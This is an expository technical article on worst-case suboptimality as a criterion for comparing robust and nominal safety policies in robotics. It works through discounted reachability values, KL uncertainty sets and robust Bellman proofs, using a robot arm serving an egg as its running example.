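# Worst-case suboptimality as a criterion for comparing robust and nominal safety policies

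## Safety values, nominal models and sets of plausible dynamics

Worst-case suboptimality is a score for safety policies, the rules by which a machine chooses actions that keep it out of failure. It is the most safety any policy could achieve under the worst conditions the designer considers plausible, minus the safety the given policy achieves under the same test. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) defines the criterion under this name and uses a robot arm that serves a fried egg as its main example.

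A robot arm tilts a spatula to slide an egg onto a plate. It fails if the egg lands on the table or turns over. Its two cameras can't measure how slippery the spatula is or how much the egg weighs, and a tilt that works for one egg may flip the next. A designer who relies on a single best guess about the friction gets a policy suited to that guess. Worst-case suboptimality measures how much that policy loses if the actual friction is unfavorable.

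### States, policies and models

The state, written z, describes the situation well enough to predict what comes next. In textbook robotics, it is a short list of positions and velocities. The egg robot has no such list and relies instead on a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded images and actions to compress camera images into a long string of numbers and predict how those numbers change. For this robot, z is that string, and the theory assumes that it contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future.

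An action a is what the machine does in one step. For the arm, an action is a small shift or tilt of the hand, and the arm takes fifteen of them a second. A policy π picks an action in each state, a = π(z). The dynamics f(· | z, a) give the probability of each possible next state z′ after the machine takes action a in state z. If one next state has probability 1, the dynamics are deterministic and can be written z′ = f(z, a).

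Much of the randomness in such a model represents missing information. Seo and Bajcsy illustrate this with a toy car whose steering command sometimes changes sign, so that a command to turn right turns it left. If the robot could observe the sign, it could predict the car's next position exactly. Because it cannot, the same state and action can lead to two different next states. Friction plays the same role in the egg example.

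The nominal model, f₀, is the single best estimate of the dynamics. For the egg robot, this is the world model's learned prediction. The uncertainty set F contains all the dynamics the designer treats as plausible, usually including f₀. F(z, a) contains the plausible distributions over the next state after action a in state z. In classical control, an expert often specifies the uncertainty set in physical terms, such as a bound on the wind. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) follows that tradition, using a disturbance variable to represent the model's errors.

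A bound on the wind has no obvious counterpart in a string of learned numbers, so Seo and Bajcsy compare whole predictions instead. Their yardstick is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which for two distributions p and q over the next state is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z′) log [ p(z′) / q(z′) ].

The KL divergence D(p ‖ q) is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The uncertainty set contains a distribution p if D(p ‖ f₀) is at most some radius ε and p puts little probability on next states unlike anything in the training data.

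To illustrate the radius, suppose the nominal model gives the egg a 90% chance of staying on course and a 10% chance of falling, while an alternative model gives 70% and 30%. The divergence of the alternative from the nominal model is 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154 with natural logarithms, so a radius of 0.16 includes the alternative but a radius of 0.1 does not. Swapping the two models changes the divergence to about 0.116. If an alternative model gives any probability to an outcome that the nominal model rules out, its divergence from the nominal model is infinite and no finite radius includes it.

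### The lowest margin ahead

The safety margin ℓ(z) measures how safe a state is at a given instant, and is positive when the state is acceptable and negative when it is a failure. For the toy car, which has to stay out of a disc of radius 0.25 metres, a natural margin is the distance to the disc's edge, made negative inside the disc. A car one metre from the centre then has a margin of 0.75. The egg task has no such distance to measure, so Seo and Bajcsy train a classifier on human labels of failure and use its output, between −1 and 1, as the margin.

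A margin looks only at the present. The safety value looks ahead, and it is simplest when the dynamics are deterministic and known. A policy π then produces a single path z₀, z₁, z₂, … from the starting state, and its safety value is the lowest margin on that path:

V(z₀) = min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(z_t).

If the margins are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and then stay at 0.6, the value is the minimum, 0.1. A positive value means that the policy never fails from this state, and its size shows how close the policy comes to failing. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, usually maximizes a sum of rewards over time. Unlike a minimum, a sum would let large margins at many other times make up for one dropped egg.

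The lowest margin from now on is either the present one or the lowest of those still to come. The value therefore satisfies an equation that links each state to its successor:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) }, with z′ = f(z, π(z)).

Replacing V(z′) with its maximum over actions gives the best value any policy can reach. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this form for a safety filter, a monitor that overrides a robot's ordinary policy when failure is about to become unavoidable. Seo and Bajcsy build on this filter.

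### From reachability to a discounted equation

The idea of scoring a policy by its lowest margin comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that identifies the states from which a controller can avoid failure under any disturbance within a given bound. It models the problem as a game in which the controller maximizes the lowest margin along the path and the disturbance minimizes it. The sign of the resulting value indicates whether failure is still avoidable from a given state.

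The classical method solves a partial differential equation on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about six variables. The learned states in Seo and Bajcsy's work can contain a thousand numbers.

Reinforcement learning can handle large state spaces, but guessing a value for every state and repeatedly correcting the guesses with the equation above can fail even in a trivial case. For example, if a state has margin 0.5 and leads only to itself, its true value is 0.5, but the equation becomes V = min{0.5, V}, which every number up to 0.5 satisfies. A learner that starts from −1 computes min{0.5, −1} = −1 at every update and never reaches the true value.

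Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle with a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1. Ganai and colleagues class their method as one for deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, Seo and Bajcsy put an expectation where the next state's value stood:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), E[V(z′)] },

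where z′ follows f(· | z, π(z)). One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it stops and the present margin is the score; otherwise the comparison with the future goes ahead as before. In the state that leads only to itself, 0.5 is now the only solution, and a learner that starts from −1 closes a tenth of the remaining error at every pass if γ is 0.9.

The same thing happens in general. If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, their expectations over the next state also differ by at most δ, and taking the minimum with the same margin cannot widen the difference. The factor γ then shrinks it to at most γδ. Such an operation is called a contraction, and by a standard theorem it has exactly one fixed point, to which repeated application converges from any starting guess. Every policy therefore has exactly one safety value under each choice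 of dynamics, which a criterion that compares policies across many dynamics needs. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove the contraction for a version in which an adversary also chooses a disturbance. The discount matters for the same reason in continuous time. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, note that the reachability equation has a unique solution with the discount but not without it.

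Fisac and colleagues checked what their program learned against analytic and numerical solutions, then moved on to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues had already obtained a contraction for a reachability problem by discounting the reward itself over time, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

Discounting makes late failures count for less. Suppose every state has margin 1 until a certain failure n steps ahead, where the margin is −1. The discounted equation gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this value is positive when the failure is at least seven steps away, even though the failure is certain. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds at the egg robot's pace. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety values for humanoid robots, uses both settings, raising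 γ from 0.9 to 0.99 while training the discounted method as a baseline. As γ approaches 1 under deterministic dynamics, the solution approaches the true lowest margin. In *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) object that Fisac and colleagues added the discount to the equation ad hoc, without deriving it from an objective defined on whole paths. That objection seems fair, though it does not affect the uniqueness of the solution.

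### Why the value is not a probability

With deterministic dynamics and no discount, a positive safety value means that the system stays safe. When the next state is random, a positive expected value does not guarantee safety. For example, if an action leads to a safe state of value 1 with probability 0.7 and to a failure of value −1 with probability 0.3, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The nominal version of Seo and Bajcsy's filter lets the robot's ordinary policy act whenever the expected value of the next state is positive, so it would allow this action despite the 30% chance of failure.

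When margins take only the values 1 and −1, the safety value is V = 1 − 2P, where P is the probability of failure before the episode ends. A failed state always has value −1. In a safe state, the minimum has no effect because nothing exceeds 1, so the equation becomes a plain average over the future. With this formula, a threshold at zero requires only that the probability of failure be below 0.5.

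Even this link fails when margins are graded. A second action, available in the same state as the one above, leaves the egg permanently near the rim of the plate, with a margin of 0.1, in 95% of cases and drops it in the other 5%. Its expected value is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.045. The first action has a much higher safety value, though it drops the egg six times as often.

In a related warning, Ganai and colleagues describe the undiscounted equation's value under random dynamics as the expected worst cost along a path (they minimize costs, so their signs are reversed), and they consider it useless where a constraint must never be violated. With graded margins, the value can be more optimistic than the expected lowest margin, because the equation averages over next states before taking the minimum. Suppose the present margin is 0 and, from the next step on, the margin stays at either 1 or −1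 forever, with equal probability. The equation gives min{0, 0} = 0, but the lowest margin on the path is 0 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages −0.5.

One can instead define safety as the probability of avoiding failure altogether. Ganai and colleagues present a function φ that does this from the other side. It is the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever entering a failure state, and it satisfies an equation of the same shape:

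φ(z) = max{ 1 if z is a failure and 0 otherwise, min over actions of E[φ(z′)] }.

On this scale the first action scores 0.3 and the second 0.05, and a designer can specify a tolerance of one dropped egg in twenty. φ does not measure near misses, so an egg teetering on the rim of the plate counts the same as one in the middle.

Seo and Bajcsy measure worst-case suboptimality in units of V, so the meaning of a gap depends on how the margins are defined. With margins of 1 and −1, a difference of 0.2 between two safety values is a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of failing before the episode ends. Graded margins don't allow this conversion, and a gap of 0.2 may reflect more failures or only closer approaches to failure.

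## The worst-case safety value and the gap to the best achievable one

A safety value belongs to one policy under one choice of dynamics. Let V_f(π, z) be the value of policy π from state z when the dynamics are f. A designer who doesn't know which dynamics in the uncertainty set F the robot will meet can score the policy by the lowest of these values,

J(π, z) = min over f in F of V_f(π, z),

which is its worst-case safety value. The gap, or worst-case suboptimality, is the distance from this score to the best one any policy could get:

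G(π, z) = [ max over π′ of J(π′, z) ] − J(π, z).

Suppose the egg rests safely on the spatula, with a margin of 1, and the robot can serve it with a fast or a slow tilt. A fast tilt either lands the egg in the middle of the plate, where the margin stays at 1, or flips it, after which the margin stays at −1. A slow tilt always leaves the egg a little off centre, where the margin stays at 0.5. Under the nominal model, a fast tilt flips the egg 10% of the time, so its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the nominal policy tilts fast. Suppose F also contains a model for an oilier spatula, under which a fast tilt flips the egg 30% of the time. The worst-case value is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the fast tilt and still 0.5 for the slow tilt, so the fast policy has a gap of 0.1 and the slow policy has none.

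These figures ignore the discount. With discounting, an expected value of x after the action becomes 1 − γ + γx at the starting state, because the present margin of 1 has weight 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.099.

The two terms of the gap can come from different models, since each policy is evaluated under the model that is worst for it. Suppose one policy has values of 0.4 and 0.9 under two models, and another has 0.8 and 0.5. Their worst cases are 0.4 and 0.5, so the first policy has a gap of 0.1, although it trails by 0.4 under the first model. Regret would reflect that 0.4 difference because it compares policies under the same model.

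### What the gap depends on

The gap depends on the state. Once the egg has flipped irreversibly, every policy scores −1, so none has a gap, no matter how risky its earlier actions were. The fast policy has a gap of 0.1 only while the egg is still on the spatula. A policy can therefore have no gap in most of the states it visits and a large one in the few where its choice matters.

If margins lie between −1 and 1, so do all safety values, because the discounted equation only averages such numbers and takes their minimum. The gap therefore can't exceed 2. The current margin ℓ(z) gives a tighter bound. Every policy's value is at most ℓ(z), since both parts of the equation are at most ℓ(z), and at least (1 − γ)ℓ(z) − γ, so the gap is at most γ(1 + ℓ(z)). In a state with margin −0.8, the gap is below 0.2 for every policy, because all values there lie between −1 and −0.8.

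Adding a model to F can lower a policy's worst-case value but cannot raise it. The best achievable worst-case value can also fall, so the gap between the two can grow or shrink. When F contains only the nominal model, the slow tilt has a gap of 0.3 and the fast tilt has a gap of zero. Adding the oily spatula model reduces the slow tilt's gap to zero and increases the fast tilt's gap to 0.1.

The gap also depends on the class of policies over which the best value is taken. Seo and Bajcsy consider policies that choose an action from the current state. An example with cumulative reward in lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how much a wider class can change the comparison. Every second step, a machine returns to a fork with two actions. One action leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, and the uncertainty set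 contains two models that differ in which action leads to the reward. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always takes the same action guarantees a total of 0, while one that tosses a coin at every visit guarantees a discounted total of about 2.37. The best policy tosses a coin only at the first visit, uses the outcome to identify the rewarded action, and takes that action from then on, which guarantees about 4.29. The policy that tosses a coin at every visit therefore has no gap relative to policies that use only the current state, but a gap of about 1.92 if memory is allowed.

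The gap is never negative if π itself is among the competitors, because the maximum is then at least J(π, z). Comparing the remembering policy only with competitors that have no memory excludes the policy itself, which gives a gap of −1.92.

The definitions use "min" and "max", which assumes that a worst model and a best policy exist. For cumulative reward with finitely many states and actions, Grand-Clément proves that a worst model exists if the uncertainty set is compact (closed and bounded), and that a best policy exists if policies may use the whole history. If either does not exist, the definitions still make sense with the greatest lower bound in place of "min" and the least upper bound in place of "max".

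### Evaluating a fixed policy

Computing J requires minimizing over every model in F, which usually contains infinitely many. An efficient method that works for uncertainty sets of any shape is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément's proof of hardness uses a case in which the policy has no choices to make. A walker moves around a network and earns a reward at each visit to one particular place. An imagined adversary picks the dynamics from F to make those visits rare. The constraints on the adversary link the transitions out of different places, so the reward can reach its lowest conceivable value only if the walker makes a round trip through every place exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore settle whether the network has such a round trip, which is an NP-hard problem.

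This difficulty goes away when the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the dynamics at each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere. Seo and Bajcsy assume a set of this kind. The adversary's task then splits into one small problem per state, and the discounted equation for a fixed policy needs only one change:

W(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), min over p in F(z, π(z)) of E_p[W(z′)] }.

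This is the robust Bellman equation for the policy π. It replaces the ordinary equation's expected next value under one model with the lowest expected next value over all plausible distributions.

The new equation is still a contraction, because taking the lowest of several expectations can't widen the difference between two guesses. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) proves this step as a separate lemma. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, W, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. If the starting guess is off by 2, the largest possible error, it takes 51 updates to bring the error below 0.01 when γ is 0.9 and 528 when γ is 0.99.

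Once the policy is fixed, only the adversary makes decisions. Grand-Clément therefore treats robust evaluation as an ordinary control problem with the signs reversed, in which the adversary's action in each state is a choice of distribution. Standard algorithms for optimizing a policy can then find the worst model.

### Why the worst case is a lower bound

Seo and Bajcsy prove that W(z) ≤ V_f(π, z) for every state z and every model f in F, so the robust calculation never overestimates a policy's safety under plausible dynamics. The proof compares two update rules for a fixed policy π, omitted from the notation below. The ordinary update T_f substitutes a guess U for the value of every state into the right-hand side of the discounted equation under f. The robust update T does the same with the robust equation. V_f is the only function that T_f leaves unchanged, and W is the only one that T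 leaves unchanged.

1. For any guess U, T U ≤ T_f U in every state. The distribution that f gives for the next state is one of those over which T takes the minimum, so the minimum can't be higher than the expectation under f.
2. Taking U = V_f gives T V_f ≤ T_f V_f = V_f. One robust update can only lower the policy's value under f or leave it where it was.
3. The robust update preserves order. If U ≤ U′ in every state, then T U ≤ T U′, because lower next values can't raise an expectation, or the lowest of several expectations, or the minimum of that with the margin. Applying T to both sides of T V_f ≤ V_f gives T² V_f ≤ T V_f ≤ V_f, and after m rounds Tᵐ V_f ≤ V_f.
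4. Since T is a contraction, Tᵐ V_f approaches W as m grows. Every term of the sequence is at most V_f, so the limit is too, and W ≤ V_f.

The theorem holds for every f in F, so W is at most J. For the reverse inequality, suppose that each state has a distribution with the lowest expected W. Because F is rectangular, these distributions together form a model g in F. For g, the robust equation for W is the ordinary one, which has only one solution, so W = V_g. J is a minimum over models that include g, so it is at most V_g. Hence W = J, and solving one equation evaluates the policy against every model in F. It also follows that the single model g is worst from every starting state. Grand-Clément establishes the same facts for cumulative reward.

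A safety filter that uses J instead of the nominal value will therefore never overestimate how safe its policy is, provided that F contains the actual dynamics. Seo and Bajcsy state this condition and calibrate F on recorded trajectories, which makes the condition likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it.

The nominal value lacks this property. As a corollary, Seo and Bajcsy state that for any policy, some model in F gives a value at or below the nominal one. Taken literally, this is a weak result, since the nominal model itself satisfies it with equality. For the slow tilt, no model in F gives a lower value. For the fast tilt, one does, with a predicted value of 0.8 and an actual value of 0.4 on the oily spatula.

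### The two tilts under a KL radius

Now replace the single oily spatula with every model within a KL radius ε of the nominal one. A fast tilt has only two outcomes, so the adversary controls one number, the probability q of a flip. The expected value is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, and the divergence from the nominal model is

D(q) = (1 − q) log[ (1 − q) / 0.9 ] + q log( q / 0.1 ).

The adversary raises q until D(q) reaches ε. The fast tilt's value falls to the slow tilt's 0.5 at q = 0.25, where the divergence is 0.75 log(0.75/0.9) + 0.25 log(2.5) ≈ −0.137 + 0.229 = 0.092. The fast tilt is therefore the better choice, even in the worst case, for ε up to 0.092. For larger ε, the slow tilt has the better worst-case value, so the fast tilt has a gap to the best achievable one.

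| KL radius ε | Highest chance of a flip | Worst case, fast | Worst case, slow | Gap, fast | Gap, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.044 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.092 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.154 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.511 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.303 | 100% | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Choosing between the tilts at random wouldn't help. The adversary sets the dynamics for each action separately, so the worst case of a mixture is the weighted average of the two worst cases, which is never higher than the better of the two.

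In the last row, the radius reaches log(1/0.1) = log 10, so the uncertainty set includes a model that makes the flip certain, and the probabilities in the nominal model stop mattering. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds generally. Once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model, the adversary can force any outcome that the nominal model allows, and the robust problem becomes planning for the worst possible path.

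The slow tilt stays at 0.5 in every row because its nominal model allows only one outcome, and no finite KL radius admits any other. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, point out that KL sets have this property by construction, whereas sets based on total variation need an extra assumption to get it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the adversary can raise the fast tilt's chance of a flip from 10% to 30%, for a worst case of 0.4. It can also give the slow tilt, which always succeeds under the nominal model, a 20% chance of a flip, for a worst case of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. The fast tilt then has no gap, and the slow tilt has a gap of 0.2.

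The slow tilt is immune to the adversary only because the nominal model gives it exactly zero chance of flipping the egg. Suppose that chance were one in a million instead. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, so within a radius of 0.154 the adversary could raise the chance to about 1.75%. The slow tilt's worst case would then fall to about 0.474, which is still better than the fast tilt's 0.4 and leaves the fast tilt with a gap of about 0.074. The egg robot's world model predicts with Gaussian distributions, which give some probability to every region of states, so no action there is completely protected in this way.

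With more than two outcomes, the adversary has many probabilities to set, but finding the lowest expectation still requires a search over only one number, λ:

min over p with D(p ‖ f₀) ≤ ε of E_p[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_f₀[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λε }.

Panaganti and Kalathil credit this formula to Iyengar (2005). The worst distribution is the nominal one with each probability multiplied by exp(−V/λ) and the results rescaled to add up to 1. This gives more weight to outcomes with low values, and a smaller λ makes the shift stronger. For the fast tilt and a radius of 0.154, the best λ is about 1.48. The nominal odds of a flip, 1 to 9, grow by a factor of exp(2/1.48) ≈ 3.86 to 3 to 7, which is the 30% in the table. The two terms in the braces are 0.628 and 0.228, a difference of 0.400.

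Seo and Bajcsy can't use the formula directly, because their uncertainty set also excludes next states unlike the training data. They train a second network to shift the world model's predictions toward low safety values, with a penalty when the shifted predictions leave the set. This network only approximates the minimum. If it doesn't find the worst plausible shift, the computed worst-case value is too high, and the lower bound no longer holds for that value.

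### Overestimated safety and nominal suboptimality

Overestimation is an error in predicting one policy's safety. If a designer predicts a safety value of 0.8 for the fast tilt and the robot then encounters the oily spatula, the designer has overestimated the policy's safety by 0.4. The gap instead compares the policy with the best alternative, and a designer can compute it without predicting which dynamics the robot will encounter.

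A policy can be less safe than the nominal model predicts without having a gap to the best achievable worst case, and the reverse is also possible. At a radius of 0.092, the fast tilt may turn out 0.3 less safe than predicted, but it has no gap because no alternative has a better worst case. At a radius of 0.044, the nominal prediction of 0.5 for the slow tilt is correct under every model in the set, but the slow tilt has a gap of 0.1 because the fast tilt guarantees 0.6.

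One can bound a policy's overestimate without looking at other policies. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives such a bound for a single step. The expected next value can fall by at most the range of the values times the total variation distance, and within a KL radius of ε that distance is at most √(ε/2). For the fast tilt, the range is 2 and the radius is 0.154, so the bound is about 0.55, compared with an actual drop of 0.4.

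In a safety filter, the safety value determines when to override the robot's ordinary policy, and the safety policy determines what the robot does instead. If the value is too high, the filter steps in too late, while a gap in the safety policy means the robot may perform a worse manoeuvre than it could have, even when the filter steps in on time. Replacing the fast tilt's nominal value of 0.8 with its worst-case value of 0.4 corrects the prediction, but the gap remains as long as the robot keeps tilting fast. Seo and Bajcsy attribute both faults to filters that rely on the nominal model alone.

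Suboptimality under the nominal model is a comparison between policies, like the gap, but it uses only f₀:

max over π′ of V_f₀(π′, z) − V_f₀(π, z).

The shortfall from the nominal optimum equals the gap when F contains only f₀. With a larger set, the two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. At a radius of 0.154, the fast tilt is optimal under the nominal model and has a gap of 0.1, while the slow tilt is 0.3 short of the nominal optimum and has no gap. A designer who switches to the slow tilt gains 0.1 in the worst case but loses 0.3 if the nominal model is right. The gap doesn't measure that loss, so someone who thinks the oily spatula is unlikely could reasonably look at both numbers before choosing.

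### The same difference for cumulative reward

Robust reinforcement learning already uses this criterion, but with a different value. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards. Researchers in this field measure a policy by subtracting its worst-case return from the best achievable one. The gap in this section is the same, except that it uses the lowest margin instead of a sum of rewards. Panaganti and Kalathil trace the robust framework to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Grand-Clément dates robust decision models of this kind to 1973.

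They use this gap to define a good enough policy. A policy is ε-optimal robust if its gap is at most ε, which now denotes a tolerance instead of a radius. Panaganti and Kalathil require this in every state. Ghosh and colleagues require it only in the state where an episode starts, which is weaker because the policy may do badly in states that rarely come up. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same gap, state by state, to a sample-based planning algorithm. One step in its proof also holds for safety values. It compares a policy with the robust policy under the model that is worst for the first policy. The first policy's gap is at most the difference between their values under that model, because the robust policy's value there can't be lower than its worst-case value.

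Much of this literature concerns how many samples from the nominal model an algorithm needs before its policy's gap falls below the tolerance ε. In Panaganti and Kalathil's bounds, the number grows as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples the data needed. Wang and colleagues tighten the bound for KL sets in other respects but keep this dependence when the radius is at most 1. At radii of log(1/p) and above, their bound does not depend on the tolerance. This makes sense because planning for the worst path requires knowing which outcomes can occur, but not their exact probabilities.

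In these studies the algorithm already optimizes for the worst case, and the gap arises because its data are limited. Seo and Bajcsy's nominal policy would have a gap even with unlimited data if the best action under f₀ performs poorly in the worst case. The gaps also differ in scale. Rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 a gap in return can be as large as 100, whereas a gap in safety value can't exceed 2 for any γ. A tolerance of 0.1 is therefore much stricter for returns than for safety values.

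Ghosh and colleagues use "robust regret" to mean the sum of the gaps of the policies that a learner uses in successive episodes. The name can mislead because each gap compares two worst cases, possibly under two different models. The sum therefore doesn't measure regret in the sense of value lost under a single model.

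## Why an exact robust policy has zero gap

In the example of the two tilts, the slow tilt has zero gap once the KL radius reaches 0.092, and a robust policy picks it at any larger radius. More generally, Seo and Bajcsy prove in their Theorem 2 that if the uncertainty set F is rectangular, the robust policy has zero gap from every state.

In the proof, W_π is the solution of the robust Bellman equation for a policy π, and W_rob is the solution when π is the robust policy π_rob.

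1. For every policy π and state z, the worst case over whole models equals the solution of the robust Bellman equation: J(π, z) = W_π(z).
2. The robust policy maximizes that solution in every state: W_rob(z) ≥ W_π(z) for every policy π and state z.
3. Hence J(π_rob, z) ≥ J(π, z) for every policy π. No policy has a better worst case, so G(π_rob, z) = 0.

The equality J = W_π follows from rectangularity, as the previous section showed. If the same unknown friction acts in many states, W_π is only a lower bound on J, and the policy with the highest lower bound need not have the highest J.

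### One policy that is best from every state

Seo and Bajcsy assume that a policy which is optimal in the robust Bellman equation maximizes W_π at every state. Most of the argument is needed to prove this, because a policy could conceivably do better from one state by doing worse from another. Grand-Clément proves the corresponding fact for cumulative reward, using only that the updates preserve order and are contractions. The discounted safety updates have both properties, so the same proof applies to them.

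Let T_π be the robust update for a fixed policy π, and let T_max be the update that also picks the best action:

(T_max U)(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over p in F(z, a) of E_p[U(z′)] }.

Taking a maximum can't widen the difference between two guesses, so T_max is a contraction and leaves exactly one function, W_max, unchanged. In each state, the robust policy picks an action that achieves the maximum when U = W_max.

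- For this policy, T_π and T_max do the same thing to W_max, so T_π leaves W_max unchanged too. Since T_π has only one fixed point, W_rob = W_max.
- For any other policy π, T_π uses one particular action where T_max uses the best one, so W_π = T_π W_π ≤ T_max W_π. Applying T_max again and again preserves the inequality, and the right-hand side approaches W_max. Hence W_π ≤ W_max = W_rob in every state.

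Grand-Clément also proves the converse for cumulative reward: a policy that is best from every state must pick a maximizing action in every state. This does not hold for safety values, because the equation takes the minimum of the present margin and the value of the next state. Suppose the egg is close to the rim of the plate, with a margin of 0.1, and two actions lead to states with guaranteed values of 0.5 and 0.9. The value of the present state is 0.1 either way. A policy that takes the action leading to 0.5 can therefore have zero gap in every state, even though the other action would put the egg in a better position.

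### When a worst model and a best action exist

The proof assumes that for each action, some plausible distribution gives the lowest expected value, and that some action gives the highest of these worst-case values. With finitely many states and actions, a worst model exists if the uncertainty set is compact. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) notes that for discounted rewards, if such a set is also nonempty, there is a best policy that uses only the current state. A KL ball is compact, and the same argument applies to safety values.

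The egg robot has a continuum of states and actions, so the theorem's conditions can fail in more ways. The KL ball still contains a worst distribution, the nominal one reweighted by exp(−V/λ), even with infinitely many outcomes. But Seo and Bajcsy also limit the probability of next states unlike the training data, to 1% in their toy-car experiments, and the two conditions together can leave F(z, a) empty. If the nominal model gives such states a 50% probability, any distribution within the 1% limit has a divergence of at least 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.64 from the nominal one. If the KL radius is smaller than that, no distribution meets both conditions, and the theorem doesn't apply.

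A best action may also fail to exist. If slower tilts are always safer and the robot may use any speed above zero, there is no safest speed, because half of any speed is safer. A best action exists if the range of actions includes its endpoints, as the toy car's steering range does, and the worst-case expectation varies continuously with the action. Without a best action, every policy may have a positive gap, but the designer can make the gap as small as they like. If a policy's action in each state brings the worst-case expectation within η of its least upper bound, the gap is at most γη/(1 − γ), which is 0.099 for γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001.

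### The order of moves

In the robust equation, the maximum over actions is outside the minimum over distributions, so the equation can be read as a turn-based game. The robot picks an action, an adversary who has seen the state and the action picks a plausible distribution, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. Grand-Clément describes robust decision problems with rectangular sets in this way.

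The adversary gains nothing by moving second. It can choose the worst distribution for every action in every state in advance, judged by W_max, and because F is rectangular, these distributions together form a single model g in F. The robot can't do better than W_max even if it knows g beforehand, so the value of the game is the same whoever moves first. The pair of π_rob and g is a saddle point, meaning that the robot can't raise its value by changing only its policy, and the adversary can't lower it by changing only the model. The robust policy is therefore an optimal policy for one pessimistic model, g. Finding g requires solving the robust equation first, though, and g need not be the worst model for other policies, since how bad a next state is depends on what the policy does there.

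This also explains why the robust policy doesn't need to randomize. Randomizing helps only against an adversary who must commit before seeing which action is drawn, and this one can choose a separate response to each action. Ho and colleagues credit this result for cumulative reward to the 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

For the machine at the fork in the previous section, tossing a coin helped because the adversary had to pick one model for both actions. A rectangular set would give the adversary more freedom by including a model in which neither action leads to the reward, so no policy could guarantee anything, even by tossing a coin. Ho and colleagues point out that when an uncertainty set ties the actions in a state together, every optimal policy may have to randomize.

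Memory doesn't help against a rectangular set either. A policy that uses the whole history still can't get more than W_max under g, and its worst case can't be better than its value under g. The robust policy therefore has zero gap even if competing policies can use memory and randomize, so the choice of policy class, which mattered so much at the fork, makes no difference here. The adversary also gains nothing by changing the dynamics from step to step, because the robust update already allows for the worst distribution in F(z, a) in each state. The guarantee holds even if, for example, the friction varies while the egg slides, as long as each step stays within the set.

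### The missing discount

Seo and Bajcsy say that their robust policy solves the equation without a discount,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over p in F(z, a) of E_p[V(z′)] },

but the worst-case values in their theorem come from discounted equations. Read literally, the theorem is false. Margins never fall below −1, so the constant V = −1 solves the undiscounted equation in every state. Judged by that solution all actions are equally good, and any policy at all counts as robust. That includes the policy that tilts fast, which has a gap of about 0.1 at a radius of 0.154.

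Discounted and undiscounted values would still disagree about some policies even if we required the largest solution of the undiscounted equation, which excludes the constant −1 whenever a better solution exists. Suppose the dynamics are known exactly and the present margin is 1. One action leads to a margin of 0.3 forever, and another keeps the margin at 1 until a certain failure 106 steps later. Without a discount, the first action has a value of 0.3 and the second −1. With γ = 0.99, their values are about 0.307 and 0.311. The policy that takes the first action is optimal without a discount but has a gap of 0.004 in the theorem's discounted values. The policy that takes the second action has no gap, even though it drops the egg after about seven seconds.

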